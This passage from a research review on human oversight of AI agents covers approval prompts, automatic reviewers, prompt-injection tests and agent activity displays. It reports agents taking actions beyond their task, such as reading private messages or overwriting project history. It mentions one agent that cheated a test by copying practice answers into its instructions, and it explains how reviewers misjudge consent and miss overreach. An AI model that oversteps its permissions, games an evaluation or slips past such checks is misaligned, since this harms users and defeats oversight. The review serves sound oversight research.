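|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 0% | None |

In a later experiment, students found 78.9% of the letters that matched most of the planted targets, up from 70.5% without planting, so they still missed about a fifth despite a respectable d. False alarms didn't increase. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they did in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven remedies and found that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

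An agent's dashboard might plant a failure by asking Joan to approve a hotel for the wrong weekend, then tell her it was a test as soon as she answered. Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking showed that planted targets drew people's attention to similar-looking things but didn't make them search more thoroughly. Joan might therefore get better at checking dates and still overlook a dental appointment the agent had moved. She might also blame the agent for errors the dashboard had invented, which is Bainbridge's objection.

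Making people decide before they see the AI's answer is one form of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms in 2021 with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. Some participants had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose its designs by user satisfaction would drop the effective ones. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs would do least for the people who are least inclined to check.

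Joan can't decide everything before the agent does, or there would be no point in having one, but the payment prompt could ask what she expected the flights to cost before it showed her the total. If she typed $900 and then saw $1,312, she would have a reason to look again even if she wasn't alert at twenty past three. She would need a rough idea of what flights cost, though, and every prompt would take longer to answer, including the many with a correct total.

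## Controlled trials of approval prompts for agents

Joan's payment prompt protects her only if she presses "deny" when something is wrong. Two trials from the summer of 2026 measured how often people refuse an agent's bad requests. Testers on a coding job refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, whereas nonexperts supervising an everyday assistant refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond its task.

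### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lower figure comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

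Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automatic reviewer, on the same commands. The company reports the totals and the cases where the tester and the reviewer disagreed, and the other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

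If these testers had also checked the commands the reviewer allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed, whereas they would have caught about 16 at their usual refusal rate. People and the model apparently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those looked less alarming.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. The drop looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt was timed at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked faster.

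The 13.6% figure may be a poor measure of how careless people are with their own computers, because a tester who approves a destructive command in a practice environment loses nothing. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most subscribers a week later. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that the reviewer would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's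 actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data cover only Claude Code, which means many nonexperts will get a design whose main trial involved coding.

### What automatic reviewers read and what they miss

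According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't read the web pages or files the agent has opened, because those may contain planted instructions (an attack called prompt injection). A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them.

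The first pass alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 routine actions from Anthropic's employees. Adding the second pass reduced that to 0.4%, but the share of real overreach that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The overreach figures are rough because they come from only 52 actions.

If 5 actions in 1,000 were harmful, about half of this reviewer's alarms would be real, compared with one in twelve for the detector in the earlier example.

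In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a developer had asked the agent to clean up some proposed changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Joan asked the agent to put everything in her calendar, and a reviewer could easily make the same mistake by taking that as permission to move the dentist appointment.

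In a related test, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026, *Options, Not Clicks*) replayed 50 working sessions from six developers and marked 291 actions that went beyond the scope the user had approved earlier, such as deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode stopped 6 of them, while the researchers' own system caught 278. They acknowledge that auto mode was built to judge whether an action is dangerous in itself, but a safe action can still go beyond what the user approved.

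Products differ in what their reviewers are allowed to read. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened results of the agent's earlier actions and can look things up. If Joan asks her agent to cancel "my hotel" and the agent takes a booking number from her email, a reviewer that can't read the email can't check that the number is hers. But letting the reviewer read the email could also expose it to any instructions planted there.

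Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against such attacks, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. In Codex, 19% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Claude models was only 0.09% without a reviewer, so the test shows much more about the models' own resistance than about what auto mode adds.

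### Nonexperts supervise a simulated day

The higher figure comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each was paid $10 and spent about 11 minutes supervising a scripted assistant through a day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The assigned task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other 7 were overreach. Every prompt described the action in plain words and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

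Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed the actions it classified as fitting the request, and participants decided on the rest. In the third, participants set standing rules in advance by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

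| | Approve every action | Automatic review plus prompts | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 53.9% reflects the participants' decisions more than the reviewer's. The reviewer referred all 7 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked 3 of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

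The approval rates for individual actions show what people were willing to let through.

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Automatic review plus prompts | Own standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
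| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Most people saw no harm in the phone call, which is hard to call a mistake, and someone may also have wanted the insurance. Excluding the phone call, participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 68% of overreach. A third of participants let the assistant read their private messages for no stated reason, which is harder to explain away.

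### Why people's own rules protected them least

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote in advance, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. An "ask me first" rule leads to an ordinary approval prompt later, so most of the rules didn't provide the expected benefit of letting people decide calmly, before a prompt interrupts them.

The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "do it automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. So of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved almost nine in ten in response to a prompt.

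"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. Spending, sending and deleting each covered both required and unwanted actions, so choosing "never" for all three would have blocked 6 of the 11 things the assistant was supposed to do. The task required no private data, so "never" wouldn't have blocked any required action there, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance that the assistant would have no good reason to read their messages.

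It is less clear why they then approved two-thirds of the requests, when people who saw every action approved 40%. Selection could explain part of the difference, because anyone strict enough to choose "never" didn't get a prompt. But more overreach also went ahead overall, which selection can't explain. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, or assumed that any request that reached them must fit their rules. Yan's trial can't show which explanation, if either, is right.

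Yan also first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for standing rules to even out the groups. Among the 94 usable participants from the random stage, standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, so the extra recruits didn't create the gap. However, only 16 of the 94 had standing rules. In the full sample, the gap was 20 points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automatic review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

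Participants felt highly in control under all three designs, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. A company that relied on such ratings would have no reason to think the rules were failing. The rules didn't reliably save time either, but writing them took only about half a minute, so they might save time over many days.

### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

The two trials differ in so many ways that their figures don't contradict each other. The table lists the differences most likely to matter. No trial has varied them one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgment.

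| Difference | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants | Tested with agent prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common bad actions were | One in a session that could exceed 50 prompts | 7 in 18 | No |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description | Partly |
| Who answered | Paid testers on a coding job | People outside the software industry | Only indirectly |
| What else they had to do | Coding | Nothing | No |
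| What they could lose | Nothing, in an obvious test environment | Nothing, but the story involved their own money and messages | No |

The two studies differed in how common bad actions were. Anthropic's testers had seen only harmless prompts before the dangerous command appeared, and people tend to miss rare targets (the low-prevalence effect). Yan's participants met overreach at least every few minutes, and anyone who had caught the lounge pass had a reason to read the next request. Fatigue over a long session can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Refusals also don't simply rise with the share of bad requests. In Yan's automatic-review group, 7 of 10 prompts were overreach, but people refused no more of the overreach than participants who saw it in 7 of 18 prompts. Both shares are far above anything Joan would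 meet, though.

Someone can read a command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies 31 incident reports, out of 290, in which an approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One prompt was for running a setup script, which looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, which it has filled with the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four prompts.

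| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the overall consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

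In Hossain and colleagues' trial, the refusal rate for unsafe requests was 31 percentage points higher with the fullest prompt than with the shortest, a large effect compared with the 46-point gap between Anthropic's and Yan's trials. Most of the gain came from showing more facts. The last step, which only organised them better, may have added nothing, because the 95% interval for its effect included zero. The trial varied how much information people got, but not whether it came as a command or in plain words.

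The wording also seems unlikely to explain Anthropic's result. The company describes the commands as clearly dangerous, and people hired for a coding study should have understood them. It seems more likely that most didn't read them.

Technical skill may not help people much in noticing when an agent has been manipulated, though it would be surprising if nonexperts were simply better at it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated, including a travel agent that inflated a competitor's price to favour one company. Technical professionals noticed something odd slightly less often than other participants, whichever kind of warning they saw.

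The type of warning made some difference. Among participants who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something unusual, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder with every reply and 25.0% of those who had to acknowledge a dialog before the work could continue. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these comparisons are shaky. Although the dialog appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, three-quarters of the people in that group reported nothing unusual.

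Yan told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", whereas Anthropic's testers had code to produce, and each prompt delayed them. The misses in the flight simulator experiments also depended on people having other tasks. The difference in tasks and the rarity of bad actions are probably the main reasons for the gap.

Nobody in either trial risked anything, and people might be more careful with real money. Joan has $1,312 at stake and gets prompts in plain words, which should help her. But like Anthropic's testers, she has a job to do and has already seen a run of harmless prompts. Her refusal rate could fall between the two figures or outside them.

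### Approving plans and steps

Joan accepted her agent's plan after reading two lines of it, and reading the rest might not have helped much. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking a flight. Half could edit the agent's plan before it started. Within each half, some people approved or corrected each step as the agent carried it out, while for the others the steps ran automatically.

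Three of the six plans had a flaw. In one, a single step combined two currency trades, so the agent carried out only one of them. Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% of participants distrusted the flawed plans. Letting participants edit a plan made them no better at telling good plans from bad.

Editing raised the share of correct results for the currency plan from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been perfect. When the steps ran automatically, the agent set the alarm correctly 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time with plans that people could edit.

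Approving each step worked better when the agent's mistake was obvious. For a trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, those who checked each step got a correct result 23% of the time, compared with 6% when nobody checked. On the other tasks, step approval made no reliable difference to whether the result was correct. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Newer agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so the mistakes left for people to catch are the subtle kind that participants in this study handled badly.

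It matters when a person checks an agent's steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place checkpoints from the chance of an error at each step and the time needed to check, find the error and redo the work. Forty-eight people from a university then supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them.

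Nearly all of the gain came from errors early in the task, where checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late errors. For Joan, this favours a check of the dates and budget before the agent starts comparing hotels.

The study's design also favored checkpoints, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each of the 8 shopping steps had an 87.5% chance of being right, giving the whole task a 34% chance (0.875⁸) of going well. At 99% per step, that chance would be 92%, and most checks would find no errors.

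Another design treats not interrupting the agent as approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves on manipulative websites and supervised a video of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight more. Letting the video play counted as agreement. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulation but also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

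### Narrower permissions

Yan's participants may have avoided firm rules because the choices were so broad. Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers narrower choices. When an agent wants to search for a file, the user can allow all future searches in one folder, and the system asks again if the agent looks elsewhere. An email permission can likewise be limited to one attachment and one recipient.

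Sixteen people, nine of whom used agents daily, tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts, doing three tasks with each. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Those permissions then let 41.9% of the agent's actions proceed without a prompt. Fifteen of the sixteen preferred ConLeash. This suggests that people will commit to a rule in advance if it is narrow enough, but it doesn't establish that they let fewer unwanted actions through.

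Participants also wrote limits in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. ConLeash turned 45 of 48 into working rules, and the three that failed were vague, like "don't touch my photos". The rule "don't move existing appointments" would have saved Joan's dental appointment, but only if she had thought to write it beforehand. Nobody has tested narrow permissions on a larger group of nonexperts.

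### The strongest case for each design

The evidence favors automatic review for actions that would be harmful for almost anyone. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 800 commands that testers approved and missed only 6 that they refused, and it didn't get worse as the session went on. Hossain and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, found further support in tests of agents that handled email, documents and purchasing. Their software blocked any action that it judged to break the user's instructions or couldn't assess. With one of the agents, this reduced the runs in which harmful actions went through from 52 to 6 of 120 attacked runs, while legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. The software had complete records in these tests, and it blocked far more legitimate work when some were missing.

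The main reason for checkpoints is that some choices depend on what a particular person wants. A model can't determine whether Joan would like the $12 insurance unless she has told it, and the reviewer is known to misjudge consent. Yan's participants had short descriptions and spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and they stopped more than half of the overreaching actions they saw, all of which would have gone ahead without the prompts.

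A rough calculation shows how much the choice between them matters. It assumes that 5 out of 1,000 actions are harmful and uses Anthropic's published error rates for its reviewer.

| Arrangement | Prompts | Harmful actions stopped (of 5) | Harmless actions the reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything, refusing 13.6% of harmful actions | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Person approves everything, refusing 59.6% | 1,000 | 3.0 | 0 |
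| Reviewer asks the person about flagged actions, and she refuses 53.9% of the harmful ones | 8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Reviewer blocks flagged actions itself | 0 | 4.2 | 4 |

The second row is unrealistic, since nobody would stay that alert through 1,000 prompts. The third stops about three times as many harmful actions as the first, with less than 1% of the prompts. Blocking outright stops the most, and wrongly blocking an action often does little damage because the agent can look for another way. But Joan will want the reviewer to ask her before it blocks the only flight that fits her dates.

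## Usability studies of agent activity displays

Joan needs to know how the agent chose a flight, both to answer well when a reviewer asks whether to allow it and to judge the report she reads that evening. Researchers have tested how well people can check an agent's work from traces, summaries and other activity displays, usually with a few dozen participants at most. Most participants knew that checking was their job, so they were probably more careful than Joan would be at the end of a working day.

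### Three studies of one agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser. The agent's trace shows the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

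In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once and could correct the agent or start again. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket and in five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website. The hardest job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and the result was wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

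The aquarium errors were easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other by happening to watch at the right moment.

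One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log showed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The log was the agent's own account rather than a measurement of the basket's contents, and nothing on the screen indicated this.

This study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the ten wrong answers were due to the poor display and how many to the hard question or the agent's mistakes. Participants did complain that the trace was long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a job after working on another.

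For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants looked at finished jobs and decided whether the agent's answer was right.

| Design | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written account with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
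| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The gap between 39% and 65% is six answers out of 23. Each design also had its own questions, which may explain some of the gap.

Half of the participants defended a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible step looks the same whether the agent carried it out well or badly.

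Leaving out the agent's process also caused problems. Some participants found it hard to connect the specification to what the agent had done. Participants opened the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. On average, they liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the full trace came first.

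### Faster, surer and no better at finding errors

The display in the third study showed the specification next to the full trace, and clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

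The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which is read like the d in the planted-target experiments (0.2 is small, 0.8 large) but is corrected for small samples. For example, people who caught an error averaged 271 seconds with the standard trace and 230 with the new display. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.66, or −0.65 after correction and rounding.

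| Measure | Standard trace | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it does so by a hair. The time saving could be chance.

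People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the standard trace and 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole improvement came from accepting two more right answers.

The effect on confidence is more worrying than the average suggests. With the standard trace, people who accepted a right answer rated their confidence at 5.05, and people who accepted a wrong one rated it at 3.64, so at least some of the second group had doubts. With the new display, the figures were 4.71 and 4.82, so people were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones. If Joan had the same experience, she would lose the slight unease that might have made her look at the hotel again.

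Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers placed the ticks by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They could use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

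### One run in three forms

Suppose Joan asks for a hotel in Lisbon for four nights, with two beds and free cancellation, for no more than $1,000 including tax. The agent recommends a room for $998, but it has made four mistakes: the room has one double bed, the rate is nonrefundable, the agent guessed the tourist tax, and it checked only one booking site.

The raw trace has 140 lines, including these:

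- 41: Clicked element "Sort by price"
- 42: Scrolled down
- 58: Opened room page. "Double room, 4 nights, $966"
- 63: Opened hotel policies. "Most rates include free cancellation"
- 71: Searched for Lisbon tourist tax. Page did not load
- 72: Using $4 per person per night. Total $998

A summary of steps is much easier to read:

1. Searched a booking site for hotels in Lisbon
2. Compared 18 hotels by price and location
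3. Checked the room and the cancellation policy
4. Added tourist tax and confirmed that the total was under $1,000

A list of requirements and assumptions is about as short:

- Four nights: met
- Two beds: not confirmed
- Free cancellation: met
- No more than $1,000 including tax: met
- Assumption: tourist tax is $4 per person per night (official rate not found)

| Mistake | Raw trace | Summary of steps | Requirements and assumptions |
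|---|---|---|---|
| One double bed | Visible in line 58 | Hidden | Exposed as "not confirmed" |
| Nonrefundable rate | Hinted at by "most rates" in line 63 | Hidden | Hidden behind "met" |
| Guessed tax | Visible in lines 71 and 72 | Hidden | Exposed as an assumption |
| Only one booking site | Clear only after reading every line | Exposed in step 1 | Hidden |

The raw trace contains evidence of all four mistakes, but Joan would have to read 140 lines to find it. The summary is least useful for catching mistakes in the details, because "checked the cancellation policy" is true and sounds reassuring. It is most useful for spotting the missing step. A participant in the design study caught an error this way, by noticing that the agent's process had left out one of the criteria.

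The list lets Joan see two mistakes at a glance and judge both without knowing how agents work. But marking free cancellation "met" is worse than leaving it unmarked, because it gives her a reason not to check. The "met" beside the price is also uncertain, because the total rises to $1,006 if the tax is $5 a night instead of $4. A better list would mark the price as met only if the tax assumption holds, and would put the words "most rates include free cancellation" beside the requirement they are supposed to prove.

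### Watching the agent instead of the page

People watching a live view can also miss manipulative tricks on the page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* had 22 people do eight tasks themselves and watch a video of Operator doing eight others. Every web page contained one trick, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data or a dubious claim about how few items were left. Participants reported noticing nothing in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of those they did alone.

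The researchers attribute this to attentional tunnelling, concentrating so closely on one thing that you miss what is around it. Four people said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The seven-point gap in self-reports is weak evidence compared with these interviews, and the paper reports no statistical test of it.

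Tunnelling differs from the complacency in the flight simulator experiments, where people had other tasks to attend to. Here, participants had nothing to do but watch the screen, and their attention followed the agent. A livelier or better-designed view of the agent's actions could make the tunnelling worse.

The display was tiring to use. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, as is common in commercial agents. Eight people said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, such as whether it had picked the cheapest product.

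Yet people avoided more of the tricks when they watched than when they were alone. Avoidance was higher for ten of the sixteen tricks, the same for four and lower for two. (The paper's text reports improvements for 14 of 16, apparently by counting the ties.) For instance, 33% of people avoided the pre-ticked box when alone and 80% when watching.

Some of this came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even if they hadn't spotted the trick. Operator's own behavior probably helped too. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other 5. Participants avoided those 11 at least 90% of the time. On the other 5, they succeeded between 25% and 82% of the time, depending on the trick.

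### First-time users

The participants most like Joan are those in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025). None of the 31 had used an agent before, although most used chatbots daily and most had a degree. They used one of two commercial agents, Operator or Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or draw up a budget, and talked through what they were doing.

Participants wanted different things from the trace. Several ignored pages of it because they cared only about the finished product. Others wanted to follow along but couldn't, because the text went by too fast and the important moments looked the same as everything else. A third group found it exhausting. "It's just non-stop spewing," one said. Another saw the entries "scrolling down" and "clicking element" and couldn't tell whether they were jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong.

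That confusion matters most when something has gone wrong. Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one technical failure. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise it had failed. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and kept rewording their request until the interviewer stepped in. A line reading "Stuck for 4 minutes, the slides website isn't responding" would have helped them more than an account of the agent's reasoning. People also asked for buttons to pause and stop the agent.

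Even so, participants mostly rated the agents' usability as good to excellent on a standard questionnaire. Shome and colleagues think novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm.

### Designs said to help

Four recent systems were designed to improve on earlier agent displays. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built one of them, *AgentGUI*, for researchers and developers. It shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Each desk has a timeline, the agent's files and a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its actions.

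*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an AI agent that works in Excel. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user sees the formula and an explanation, and can ask a question, edit that step or try an alternative before going on.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the results of the agent's steps rather than the steps themselves. Its system, TaskVM, shows three things for each fact that matters to the task: the value the user wants, whether it must stay unchanged, and what the app currently shows. Joan's dental appointment would be safer in TaskVM, provided somebody had marked it as protected. A verifier that can't see the agent's reasoning uses new screenshots to check whether the agent did what it was supposed to and left the rest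 alone. In the automated tests, however, the verifier ran on the same underlying model as the agent.

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a similar view for jobs that several agents share. For a trip, the display lists goals such as flight, hotel and itinerary, and flags conflicts like a flight that clashes with an evening show. User studies are planned, but Zhou has not yet tested the display with users.

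The other three have been compared with a plainer display, and every participant used both versions.

| | AgentGUI | Pista | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8, a fairly uniform group | 16, mostly graduate students, the rest finance professionals | 37, mostly new to this kind of agent, many of them students or researchers |
| Compared with | An existing dashboard for the same agent | The same agent without pauses or explanations | A chat window and a view of the screen |
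| Main task | Look up facts in finished traces | Complete and correct a spreadsheet | Follow and redirect a replayed run |
| Performance | 93% of answers right, against 80%, and 38% faster | 53% of subtasks completed, against 50% | 85% of questions about the apps right, against 73% (not significant) |
| Feelings | Less effort and frustration | More control and trust | More trust and control over recovery |

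AgentGUI reports the clearest gain in performance, but on the easiest kind of task. Participants took a quiz on details such as which files the agent had written, with instructions on where to look. One person's score of 50% also lowered the average for the older dashboard, which would otherwise have been about 84%.

The traces included a run in which the agent had cheated by copying practice answers into its instructions. This run would have made a good test of oversight, but Zhao and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately people found information, not whether they objected to what they found.

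Pista's users understood more of what the agent had done, making an average of 4.4 relevant points when asked to explain it, compared with 2.9 for users of the plain agent, whose explanations dealt mainly with what had gone wrong. Describing a process is a different skill from finding fault with it. Pista's users also found slightly more problems per session, 2.1 against 1.8, though that count includes problems that the tool pointed out.

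Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. Their participants said they caught things they would otherwise have missed. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the pauses from that of the explanations, suggested questions and editing tools, because the plain agent had none of these. The finished spreadsheets also didn't differ much. Taking part would also require Joan to do some of the work she had delegated.

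TaskVM's users were significantly more trusting and felt better able to correct problems, and they used undo more often, 17 times compared with 4. Their attempts to redirect the agent succeeded equally often with both displays, 18 times out of 35. Yang and colleagues treat this as a check that the replayed runs gave both displays an equal chance, so the result doesn't show whether TaskVM would help people step in successfully. In a separate test without users, TaskVM's extra checking made it take about 2.2 times as long as an agent working directly, though it met all the requirements in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for the direct agent.

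### Helping people check, or persuading them

People reported more control, more trust or an easier time with every improved display, but they did not clearly catch more of the agent's mistakes in any of the comparisons. Small samples are one reason. If people normally catch 54% of wrong answers, as in the last of the Magentic-UI studies, a trial needs about 140 wrong answers judged with each display to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 70%. That study had 24, so a useful improvement or a decline could easily have gone undetected.

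Better displays would also help because people can't check what they can't find, and first-time users clearly couldn't find much in a fast stream of "clicking element" messages. Joan has a better chance of checking the guessed tax if a display shows it in one line than if it is on line 72 of a trace.

However, features that help people follow an agent's work also make them more likely to believe it. People accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible or the screen showed evidence. One Pista user trusted it more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues see this trust as earned because people could inspect each step. That would be persuasive if trust had been greater only where the work was right, but they didn't measure whether it was.

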